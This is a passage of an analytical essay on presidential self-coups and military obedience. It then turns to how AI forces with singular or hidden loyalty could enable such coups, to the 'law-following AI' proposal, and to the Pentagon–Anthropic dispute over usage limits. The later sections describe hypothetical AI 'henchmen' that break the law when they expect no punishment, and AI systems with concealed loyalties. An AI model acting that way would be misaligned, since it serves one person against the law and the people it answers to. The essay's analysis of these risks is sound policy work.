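The difference between the American and Tunisian armies may lie in what each taught its officers about professionalism. Braver (2026), in *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, describes a contradiction in the American code, which demands obedience to lawful orders so that civilians stay in control, but also disobedience to unethical orders so that civilians can't misuse the military. The Tunisian general who spoke to Grewal thought that refusing his president would bring the army into politics, while Milley thought that helping his might. Both men wanted an apolitical army, so wanting one does not determine what an officer will do.

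Teaching officers to respect human rights and obey civilians may not be enough either. In *Mixed Messages*, Joyce (2021) used a survey experiment in the Armed Forces of Liberia, which had been rebuilt from scratch under American guidance, to examine what happens when these duties conflict. Joyce found preliminary evidence that the conflict weakened support for human rights, and argues that soldiers in this position fall back on a third norm, keeping the force together. If so, a commander may care less about whether an order is constitutional than about whether refusing it would split the army.

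South Korea fits neither of Grewal's types. Its army had not ruled since the 1980s, but GIGA found that the army had failed to absorb the duty to refuse unlawful orders. Yoon had also appointed alumni of his old high school to key posts in the military, police and intelligence services. According to GIGA, a retired general, Roh Sang-won, reportedly used personal connections and influence over promotions to recruit serving officers for the plan. These commanders were closer to the officers whom Montesinos had promoted in Peru than to neutral professionals or defenders of the army's own interests. A president can cultivate such loyalists in either kind of army.

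Excluding Tunisia, roughly as many of these cases contradict the theory as support it. Grewal is right that an army's habit of obedience can help a president break the law. But an army's political history predicts its response less well than he suggests, and the president's choice of commanders may matter at least as much.

### Why commanders watch one another

An army's response to a president's order also depends on many commanders, and each has to guess what the others will do. Social scientists call this a coordination problem because each commander's best choice depends on what the others choose.

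Suppose a commander cares only about his own career and liberty. He loses *a* if he refuses and the president wins, and *b* if he obeys and the president fails. Refusing is the safer choice when he thinks the president's chance of failure is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two losses are equal, he should refuse once he thinks failure is more likely than success. If *a* is three times *b*, he needs to be more than 75 percent sure that the president will fail.

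That chance depends partly on the other commanders. Suppose five commanders control the troops around the capital, and the attempt fails if any three refuse. A commander who expects the other four to obey will obey too, even if he hates the order, because refusing would achieve nothing and could end his career. If he expects three of the others to refuse, he will refuse even if he likes the president. The same five commanders, with the same opinions, could therefore all obey or all refuse.

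A public event, such as a court ruling or a statement by the high command, can move many commanders at once because each knows that the others have seen it too. In its 2022 statement, Peru's joint command told every officer in the country that Castillo would not have the army's support. Freire Gomes, by contrast, refused Bolsonaro in private, so a colonel elsewhere in Brazil could not use his decision to judge what other officers would do.

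Crowds affect the calculation in two ways. They suggest that the president may fail, and they make obedience more unpleasant because soldiers may have to hurt people. Chin and Wright write that when masses of people oppose a coup in the streets, members of the military can get nervous and defect. Their data also suggest why officers should worry about backing a loser. They know of only one failed self-coup leader who held on for more than a year, President Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic after the flawed election of 1994. (Bukele would be another if they counted his attempt as a failure.)

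Presidents can also use public signals to persuade soldiers that a self-coup will succeed. Peru's commanders issued a communiqué minutes after Fujimori's speech, signaling to junior officers that few would join them in resisting. Saied announced his measures on television with officers around him, and the cheering crowds that night gave soldiers another reason to think he would win. If a court or an opposition party waits a day to respond, the commanders may already have chosen a side.

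Some evidence from outside self-coups supports this account. The criminologist Eva Whitehead studied cases of troops disobeying illegal orders and found that when some disobey, even indirectly, others find it easier to do the same. PsyPost's *Anti-democratic attitudes are highly contagious, new psychology study finds* describes an experiment with military recruits randomly assigned to rooms at a camp. By the end of the camp, recruits whose roommates were more favourable to authoritarian rule had become more supportive of strongman leaders, while those with anti-authoritarian roommates had become less supportive. The experiment measured attitudes rather than obedience to orders, but it suggests that soldiers' opinions are less fixed than a theory based on types of army implies.

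The law can change the risks of obeying or refusing. A legal pretext like Saied's makes obeying safer, while prison sentences like those in Brazil and South Korea make it more dangerous. But an officer who thinks the president will win has little reason to fear prosecution, because a president who has seized the courts is unlikely to use them against the people who helped him.

Foreign aid could affect that officer too. Grewal notes that most Western donors have no law requiring them to suspend aid after a self-coup, although some have one for military coups. A cut in military aid would hurt the army even if the president stayed in power. The United States has widened its own rule to cover civilian coups in which the military plays a decisive role, and Grewal wants it to widen the rule further and enforce it quickly.

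The model leaves out conscience, which is a serious omission. Kim Hyung-ki, the South Korean battalion commander, told judges that they could punish him for not relaying an order. People like him may refuse whatever the odds, and if others learn of it in time, they can refuse more safely.

### What soldiers say they would do

Brooks, Robinson and Urben surveyed 1,470 American service academy cadets in 2019 and 2020 for *Following Orders or Following the Oath?* (2024). An earlier version, *Huntington, Janowitz, or None of the Above?* (2020), identifies them as West Point cadets. The survey included a list experiment, which measures opinions people may not want to admit. Researchers give one random group a list of statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average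 and the second with 2.5, about 40 percent of people presumably agree with the sensitive one.

When cadets could hide their answers in this way, many supported following civilian orders even if the orders went against democratic traditions. Brooks and colleagues also found what they call "selective endorsement", meaning that cadets supported professional norms as long as these did not conflict with their party loyalties. This is worrying because a self-coup creates that conflict for officers who voted for the president. But cadets are students near the start of their training, and the survey came before the events of June 2020 and January 2021, which made the question much less hypothetical.

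Senior officers seem warier of political missions than junior ones. In *Who Would Support Deploying the Military to Domestic Protests?*, Hanson and Knuppe (2024) described two hypothetical protests to voters and to officers at the US Naval War College. In one, supporters of a losing candidate tried to stop states certifying an election. In the other, clashes between police and protesters turned into a riot. Between 60 and 75 percent of voters approved of sending in the military, while 25 percent of officers approved and 72 percent disapproved. Officers who had served longer were more opposed.

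*Polarization versus professionalism*, the journal article with the full results, reports a sample of 137 mid-career officers and over 800 voters. The officer sample is small, but the gap is far too large to be chance. It is less clear that the officers' reluctance would protect democracy. In the first scenario, troops would have been defending an election against a crowd, and most officers still did not want to send them. The same reluctance could keep soldiers away from a legislature that needed their help, as it may have done on 6 January 2021.

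In a larger survey, Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked 818 active-duty service members directly about unlawful orders between 13 and 30 June 2025. They reported the results in Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025). Only 9 percent said they would "obey any order", another 9 percent did not know and 2 percent had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025) described the remaining 80 percent as understanding their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even against orders.

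Far fewer, between a third and a half, said they would disobey a specific order to torture prisoners, to starve or shoot civilians, or to use a nuclear weapon against a city. When the question about the bomb came first, 69 percent said they would obey, compared with 56 percent when respondents first had to think about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. Reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by eight percentage points. Brief reminders therefore seem to make troops more willing to refuse unlawful orders, at least in a survey.

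The troops' most common example of an unlawful order, which 26 percent gave without prompting, was harming civilians. Some mentioned the Constitution, but the published results include no question about keeping legislators out of their building. An order to do so would probably be harder to recognise as a crime than an order to bomb a city, because it need not hurt anyone and soldiers routinely guard gates.

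Oberfield's *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports an experiment on how American service members respond to a president who acts against democracy, as in a self-coup. Some remained committed to following orders, while others were open to disobeying. A pro-democracy message from a bipartisan Congress made respondents more willing to disobey unlawful orders, but one from military leaders had no effect on their views.

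That finding is limited evidence against the value of the Joint Chiefs' memorandum of January 2021, because people answer a survey alone, with no colleagues to coordinate with. In a real crisis, a message from the high command could persuade an officer that others will refuse an order, even if it doesn't change his own opinion of the order. The result for Congress is more useful because it suggests that the 18 members of Yoon's party who voted against martial law may have influenced soldiers more than one would expect from their number.

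A message from one party may work less well. In a November 2025 video, six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds told troops, "You can refuse illegal orders." Trump called this "seditious behavior, punishable by death". The lawmakers stated the law correctly, but the dispute made it easier for a soldier to treat the duty to refuse as a partisan position. During a dispute over National Guard troops in California, Lee, who no longer teaches at the Army War College, told The War Horse that there is "a very high bar" for disobeying orders as unlawful and that personal moral objections do not meet it.

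What soldiers say they would do is most useful for showing whether they know the rule and which messages change their answers, and is much weaker evidence of how many would refuse. Carpenter herself calls that a "murkier question" in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. A respondent risks nothing, has time to think and usually learns from the question that the order is suspect. Opinions can also change quickly during a real crisis. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* reports that support among military-trained Americans for the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons fell by ten percentage points during a bombing campaign.

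Survey averages are also a poor guide to how the few officers whose decisions matter most will act. Bolsonaro needed the consent of three commanders, and a handful of colonels slowed Yoon. A president who chooses his commanders will not choose them at random, so their views may differ from the average.

### The cases side by side

The table below compares the seven main cases. The three presidents who got troops to a legislature, Fujimori, Saied and Yoon, had all courted or hand-picked commanders. Trump and Bolsonaro had also tried this, with less success, so courting or choosing commanders does not guarantee obedience. Legal cover is a less reliable predictor, since Fujimori had none and Yoon could at least cite a real emergency power. In the two lasting successes, Peru in 1992 and Tunisia, the public largely approved and no court stopped the president before the army had committed itself.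 Because these conditions tended to occur together, it is impossible to tell from seven cases which condition mattered most.

| Case | Legal cover | Prior inducements to the military | Court ruling | Mass protest | Military response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1992 | None | Hand-picked commanders; security powers the army wanted | None before the army acted | Little; polls favoured closing Congress | Enforced it |
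| Guatemala, 1993 | None | None known | Against the president on the first day | Grew over the week | Tolerated it, then forced him out |
| United States, 2020–21 | Fraud claims that courts rejected | Posts for generals; pressure to be loyal | Dozens against the fraud claims | A crowd on the president's side | Signalled that it would not help; received no order to enforce a self-coup |
| Tunisia, 2021 | A disputed emergency clause | Promotions and a larger public role | None; no constitutional court existed | Mostly celebrations | Enforced it |
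| Peru, 2022 | A dissolution clause whose conditions Castillo had not met | None known | None before the army acted, though judges objected | None large before the attempt failed | Refused publicly |
| Brazil, 2022 | A draft decree citing an emergency power | Commanders of his choosing | None; he never issued the decree | Camps on the president's side | Army and air force refused; navy reportedly agreed |
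| South Korea, 2024 | A martial law power, but no emergency | Loyalists in key posts | None that night; the Assembly voted to end it | Hundreds at the Assembly | Senior commanders mostly obeyed; officers below them stalled |

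## Whether AI forces that obey the executive would make self-coups easier

Serrano, Bolsonaro and Yoon all failed partly because people in uniform would not do what they wanted. Armed forces made of machines might remove that obstacle. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize power over a country. The report covers several kinds of coup, including coups by company executives. Its discussion of singular loyalty, in which an AI system obeys one person or small group ahead of the law and other authorities, is the most relevant to self-coups.

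### The argument from singular loyalty

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A ruler needs many people's cooperation to use force, and those people can refuse.
2. Advanced AI could replace those people, including soldiers.
3. A head of state could get the AI systems built to put his or her commands first.
4. A head of state could therefore carry out a self-coup without the people who might have stopped it.

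The cases in earlier sections support the claim that rulers depend on people. When Peru's army drove a tank to the steps of Congress in 1992, the driver could have refused to go, and so could the officers who sent him.

The claim about replacement by Davidson and his co-authors concerns AI that did not exist when they wrote. This AI would surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and would control robots able to replace soldiers entirely. They note that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly overtake human experts within five or ten years. The robots would not have to replace every soldier, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. Davidson made the same point in Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, saying that a loyal tenth of the force would be enough if the rest did nothing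 during a constitutional crisis. He was describing systems with hidden loyalties, but the reasoning applies equally to systems that are openly loyal.

Davidson and his co-authors expect pressure to make military systems follow the law, but they give reasons why it might fail. A head of state is usually the formal commander of the armed forces, so a demand that machines obey the president sounds like ordinary civilian control. Engineers may struggle to specify what a machine should do when authorities disagree about the law, or when the machine lacks the context to judge an order. A war or an emergency could also rush the decision. In one of their scenarios, a government facing a rival power buys robot soldiers and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody makes clear which comes first, so the robots obey some illegal orders. The scenario is plausible because nobody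 has to be planning a coup when the government buys the robots.

Davidson told Filan that current American law might allow the government to program military robots simply to follow the commander in chief. Forethought notes that a human operator is now responsible for keeping the use of military AI within the law, which is why the AI's obedience seems harmless. If robots replaced the operator too, they would obey orders that nobody had checked.

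The third premise is the most doubtful. Presidents would very probably want AI forces that obey them, since Fujimori, Saied and Yoon all made efforts to get cooperative commanders. Whether they could get such forces depends on the legislators, officers and companies who also influence what an army buys. Some of them may prefer systems designed to refuse unlawful orders, which the next section covers.

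### The decisions that stopped three attempts

In Peru in 1992 and Tunisia in 2021, the army obeyed the president within hours, so obedient AI forces would have added little. By Chin and Wright's count, more than four in five self-coup attempts by elected leaders already succeed. AI forces would therefore add risk mainly in cases where people refused to support the attempt, or where presidents never made one because they expected a refusal.

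An AI force loyal only to Serrano would have kept following his orders despite the protests and threatened sanctions that turned Guatemala's officers against him. Serrano would still have faced the sanctions and might have given up anyway, but his own army would not have removed him. Nor would it have backed Vice-President Espina's claim to the presidency afterwards, so the country would also have avoided the officers' counter-coup.

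An AI force built to follow both the president and the law would have had a harder problem in Guatemala, because it would have needed a rule for deciding whether judges whom the decree had dismissed could still void it.

In Brazil, Bolsonaro would not have needed to ask his three commanders for support if the armed forces had been machines that obeyed him. Of the three cases, this one most clearly supports the argument that obedient AI forces would make self-coups easier, because two of the commanders refused early enough to stop the decree from going beyond a draft.

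In South Korea, an AI system that obeyed the president would have passed on the order to remove legislators and sent the reinforcements that Colonel Cho Sung-hyun held back. It is less clear whether it would have held up the helicopters, as Kim Moon-sang did because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. An automated system for controlling airspace might have required the same information, unless the president's orders overrode its rules. Automation could therefore preserve the resistance in an army that comes from procedure rather than conscience.

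Machines would also have avoided the confusion that Yoon's secrecy caused among his officers. The crowd would have been in more danger, and fewer citizens might have come if they had expected machines that would hurt them if ordered to. A human commander could still have limited the use of force, as General Park did when he banned tasers.

Obedient AI forces would make a difference even where the army was willing to back a self-coup. Unlike Fujimori, a president with such forces would owe officers nothing, and would have less to fear from generals like those who later removed the presidents of Pakistan and Uruguay. Forethought warns that such a ruler could then replace even close allies with AI and no longer need anyone's support. If so, AI might do more to keep a president in power after a self-coup than to help the attempt succeed.

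An AI force would also reduce the preparation a self-coup needs. If the machines obey whoever holds the office, each new president inherits their obedience, including presidents nobody had in mind when the army bought them. With such a force, even Castillo, who had arranged nothing with his commanders, would have needed only to give a clear order.

### Ten units or one model

The more separate decisions a plan depends on, the more likely it is to fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a president needs ten military units to follow an illegal order and each has a 90 percent chance of complying. If the units decide independently, the chance that all ten comply is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent.

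Now suppose that one AI model runs all ten units, that it also complies with probability 0.9, and that every copy responds to the order in the same way. All ten units then comply 90 percent of the time. Each unit is as likely to comply as before, but the president now needs one favorable decision instead of ten.

Real soldiers fall between these extremes. Their decisions are not independent, because they have had similar training, follow the same news and watch what other units do. Suppose the mood in the army favours the president four times in five, and each unit then complies with probability 0.98. The rest of the time the mood is hostile and the probability is 0.58. The average is still 0.9, but all ten units now comply about 65 percent of the time. Soldiers also don't all make the same decision, because they differ in temperament, in what they know and in whom they would have to face.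 Copies of a single model might also make somewhat different decisions, since each would receive different information about its surroundings.

The advantage of a single model depends on the plan needing every unit. If eight of the ten are enough, enough independent units obey 93 percent of the time, slightly more often than the single model does. Yoon's plan was closer to needing every unit, because the troops had to stop a vote within a few hours and two or three delays were enough to defeat the plan. In the illustration, all ten copies of the single model also refuse together one time in ten, whereas ten independent units would almost never all refuse.

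Singular loyalty would also raise the probability of compliance above 0.9. Ten independent units that each comply with probability 0.99 will all comply about 90 percent of the time, which is about as often as a single model that complies with probability 0.9. Using many different systems therefore gives little protection if each is very obedient.

A president might also be surer, before acting, whether the military would support a coup. Forethought suggests that a head of state could ask AI advisers whether the military's systems were loyal enough to support one. Bolsonaro had to ask his commanders, and two of them later told the police.

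### Fewer military coups, fewer checks on the president

Machines that always obeyed the president would seem to solve Feaver's problem of an army strong enough to overthrow the state, since no general could turn them against the government. But they would also remove the armed forces as a check on the president. In Guatemala, the same officers were both a check and a danger within one week, refusing to keep Serrano in power and also trying to choose his successor.

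Svolik's estimates give a rough idea of what a country would gain from perfectly obedient forces. An older democracy faces a coup risk of about 1 in 200 a year, and obedience could at most remove that risk. If obedience also added more than one successful self-coup every 200 years, the country would be worse off. That threshold looks low, given that self-coups have ended more democracies than military coups since the early 1990s. A young democracy has much more to gain because its coup risk is about 1 in 33 a year. But it may have weaker courts and parties, so less would restrain a president once the army could not.

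This comparison assumes that the machines obey the president. If they instead obeyed whichever general commanded them, that general could stage a military coup without persuading any soldiers. Forethought therefore proposes dividing control. Small groups of autonomous weapons could answer to different junior officers, so that a senior commander could direct a large force only through human subordinates. Alternatively, a large group could act only on orders that several officials had approved, possibly with a court able to veto unlawful ones. Both proposals bring back people who can refuse, along with some risk that those people will use the weapons for themselves, though a plotter would need several of them to agree.

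### What a president would still need people for

Machines still need people to maintain, arm and deploy them, which is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a self-coup with no human help in the near future. But a refusal by mechanics may take effect too slowly to stop a self-coup. Castillo's attempt ended within hours and Yoon's lasted about six, while a drone can keep flying for some time after its mechanics stop work. In Guatemala, where the crisis lasted a week, a strike by technicians might have taken effect in time. A refusal by the people who deploy the machines could take effect sooner, provided they knew what the deployment was for.

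Forethought expects AI to take over physical work eventually. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs 18 dollars an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below one dollar. It also says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task, so the low cost matters only if that progress comes.

A self-coup also needs police, courts and officials. Closing a legislature takes relatively few people, but overturning an election takes many, because officials have to change, reject or annul a count. Robots outside the Capitol could have threatened Vice President Pence, but they could not have rejected the electoral votes for him. In El Salvador in 2020, Bukele had soldiers in the legislative chamber and still backed down after a court ruling. Davidson and his co-authors reply that loyal AI could replace officials as well, and they worry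 especially about bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. That concern is reasonable, but replacing officials would be a slower process, closer to executive aggrandizement than to a self-coup, because a president would have to automate those offices before the crisis, while opponents could still object.

The objection that computer logs would make orders traceable is stronger than it may seem. In Peru, Colonel Palacios offered to obey an improper order if he received it in writing, and he soon lost his post. A system that acted only on recorded orders would impose his condition on everyone who gave it orders. Written evidence, including Braga Netto's messages in Brazil and Yeo In-hyung's notes in South Korea, has helped to convict plotters. However, those prosecutions came after the attempts had failed, and a president who expects to control the courts afterwards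 has less reason to fear a record. Logs would be a better safeguard if legislators and judges could read them as the orders went out. Forethought similarly recommends that several independent parties be able to see how people use powerful AI capabilities that developers keep restricted.

Rival services may also run AI systems from different suppliers, and the military might then divide as Brazil's commanders did. Forethought recommends multiple suppliers, mainly so that one company's hidden sabotage cannot compromise the whole force. Having several suppliers works less well against open loyalty to the president. If the government tells every supplier to put the president first, all the systems will do so, even if their faults differ. It may also not be enough for a service to decline to take part, for the reason Davidson gave about a loyal tenth. Services outside the coup would have to be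 willing to protect the legislature.

### Military AI and American rules in late 2026

The United States is bringing its military drones under one command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the plan for building it. Under a memo of 30 November, a single four-star headquarters should reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The memo also calls for guidance on military career fields in robotics, so the Pentagon evidently expects people to keep running these machines. The memo proposes that Congress grant the command new powers, but adds that the defense secretary can delegate existing ones if Congress does not act.

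Putting scattered drone units under one headquarters could reduce the number of senior officers whose agreement a president needs for a self-coup. The effect depends on how much authority the services keep. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component of the command.

Ground robots have shown more modest abilities in publicly reported tests. Breaking Defense shows a test vehicle from the US Army's Project Origin in a live-fire exercise in 2021. In an October 2022 experiment, an Origin vehicle used a tethered drone to help soldiers scout an area, according to the Department of Defense. These tests are several years old, but neither came close to what Yoon wanted, which was to enter a barricaded building and bring legislators out alive. Keeping people away from a gate,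 as Tunisian soldiers did for Saied, would be a much easier task for a machine.

Software may affect self-coups before robots do. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the chain of steps leading to a strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. In a self-coup, the comparable chain carries an order from the president to the troops. If an army automated tasks such as clearing flights and directing reinforcements, it would lose some of the people who might delay an illegal order, even while its soldiers were still human.

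The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Breaking Defense reported that the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need". Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days and explain it, according to the AGORA database of AI laws. These reports could warn legislators about a weapon long before a president misused it, but they would not help once a self-coup attempt had begun.

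The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive also requires testing, operator training and controls that operators can readily understand. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote that the directive's procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area, resist tampering and allow people to shut them down. These are useful protections against accidents. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, addresses "unintended" engagements, meaning force against people or things that the operators did not mean to target. A robot that bars legislators from their chamber on the president's orders does what its operator intended, so a test for malfunctions would not catch it.

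The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) also applies only to organisations within that department, so it does not cover civilian police. In both Guatemala and South Korea, the police carried out much of the president's attempted self-coup.

The requirements above come from the 2023 version of the directive and may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. Gallego worried that so short a deadline would weaken the safeguards. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, proposed by Coons and Reed (2026), would put review and verification requirements into law, where a president could not change them alone. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate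 Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, so any such law will also have to settle what it covers.

Some provisions of NSPM-11 could make a self-coup harder, and others could make one easier. It directs agencies to buy models from several vendors and to ensure that AI operates within the law. It also requires military AI to be "steerable", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's behaviour towards a given set of objectives, and directs the Pentagon to adopt systems that respect the chain of command. It prohibits any company from being able to disable a system that the military depends on. That is sensible in wartime, but it would also prevent a supplier from switching off its product during a self-coup.

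The most relevant passage in the White House memorandum defines the chain of command as the line of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". On a strict reading, an order to close Congress would fall outside that definition. But Saied and Yoon both claimed a lawful objective, and the memorandum does not specify who would decide whether the objective was lawful if an American president made the same claim.

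## AI built to refuse unlawful orders, and who sets its limits

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that AI systems doing government work judge whether an order is lawful and refuse if they conclude it is not. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, began a dispute over who may limit what military AI does, which has gone through two federal courts.

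### Loyal agents and AI henchmen

The proposal is about AI agents, which the article defines as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. O'Keefe and his co-authors want these agents to be loyal to their principal, the person or body instructing them, but only within the law. "AI henchmen", by contrast, are just as loyal but decide whether to obey the law by weighing the consequences of breaking it. The preprint of *Law-Following AI* (2025) compares a henchman to a drug smuggler who obeys traffic laws because a police stop would expose the cargo.

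An AI henchman might therefore obey the law for years. It would be most likely to break the law during a self-coup, because a president who expects to control the courts afterwards has little to fear from doing so. Years of lawful behavior would be little evidence of how it would act then.

The article argues that loyal AI agents will not follow the law by default, and that there may be a market for agents willing to break it for their owners. Courts could hold owners liable for what their agents do, but the article calls liability a weak safeguard in government, where immunity often protects officials and the state. American presidents are an extreme case because in 2024 the Supreme Court recognised that they have broad immunity for official acts.

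O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and to require developers to build agents that obey the law. They do not expect agents to obey every law perfectly. They care most about the core of constitutional and criminal law, along with basic tort law, and are unsure which other laws to include. A short list would be enough for self-coups, because a system would mainly need the rules on who may dissolve the legislature, remove judges, annul an election or declare an emergency, and on what conditions.

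Older proposals had programmers translate a few legal rules into code. The article argues that this is no longer necessary because current models can read statutes and rulings in ordinary language. Future agents could look up the applicable law, follow changes to it and consult lawyers in hard cases. They could also sometimes take actions they think may be illegal, which is sensible for everyday work because lawyers can find a possible objection to almost anything. In a constitutional crisis, however, the outcome may depend on how much legal risk the agent tolerates.

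For government and other high-stakes uses, the paper proposes that anyone wishing to deploy an agent first demonstrate that it follows the law. It also suggests technical measures to keep AI henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure. It leaves many institutional questions open, and the most important for self-coups is who would grant permission to deploy an agent. An agency that answers to the president would be a poor choice. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already has this weakness, because the officials who review a weapon work for the executive that wants it.

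### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the background to the dispute, which is mostly uncontested. Anthropic built separate models for national security users, called Claude Gov, and loosened its usage policy for those users, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these limits for some time. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to 200 million dollars.

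That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive military procurement. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

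Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this order had no basis in statute.

The Pentagon had practical reasons for its position. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) argued that the two prohibited categories had considerable grey areas, and that the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier or have Claude unexpectedly block one. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. The court treated this as an offer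 to relax a limit, but the Pentagon was right to object to the arrangement, because an officer in the middle of an operation should not have to call a company for permission. Hegseth went further and accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations.

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. He objected to autonomous warfare on the grounds that Claude was not reliable enough for it. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) noted that the Pentagon can already collect social media posts and concealed carry permits, and that AI could greatly increase what it can do with them. Law-following AI faces the same problem, because a system that checks only legality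 will allow anything the law does not yet prohibit.

Anthropic wanted limits stricter than the law, and the Pentagon wanted no limits beyond the law, which it meant to interpret itself. Neither was asking for law-following AI. An order to close Congress would fall outside "all lawful uses", but under that clause nobody outside the government would have a say before the troops moved. Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous weapons and surveillance of the population, would not have helped much either, because a president could use Claude to plan a cordon of human soldiers around the Capitol without breaching them. The limits also existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

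### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. The California judge ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. She also held that the first law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, did not apply to Anthropic. She read that law as covering covert acts, and Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms.

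She doubted that the Pentagon believed its own case. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a risk. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". The government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. But she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

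The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September under the second law, a broader one from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinions. The judges held, by two votes to one, that a supplier can count as a risk under this law if it might "manipulate" a product in a way that stops it from working, whatever the motive. Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

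Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law applied only to deception or subversion, not to "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning applies with more force to a company selling law-following AI. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared a change to Claude's design that would block functions it "deems contractually authorized and necessary". A supplier that trained a model to refuse unlawful orders would be deliberately building in such a block, and the Pentagon would judge which functions were authorised. A court might well distinguish the two cases, since no contract can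 authorise a crime. But the supplier could have to make that argument after losing the Pentagon as a customer, because the majority also held that Anthropic's chance to respond could come after its exclusion.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it also says American firms now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the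 full court to rehear the case, because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, one designation is void and the other remains in force.

Without waiting for the outcome, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other suppliers' models by September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Users of Maven, a military system built by Palantir, were using OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model. More suppliers would make a self-coup harder only if their models might respond differently to the same order, but Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause is supposed to be in all their contracts.

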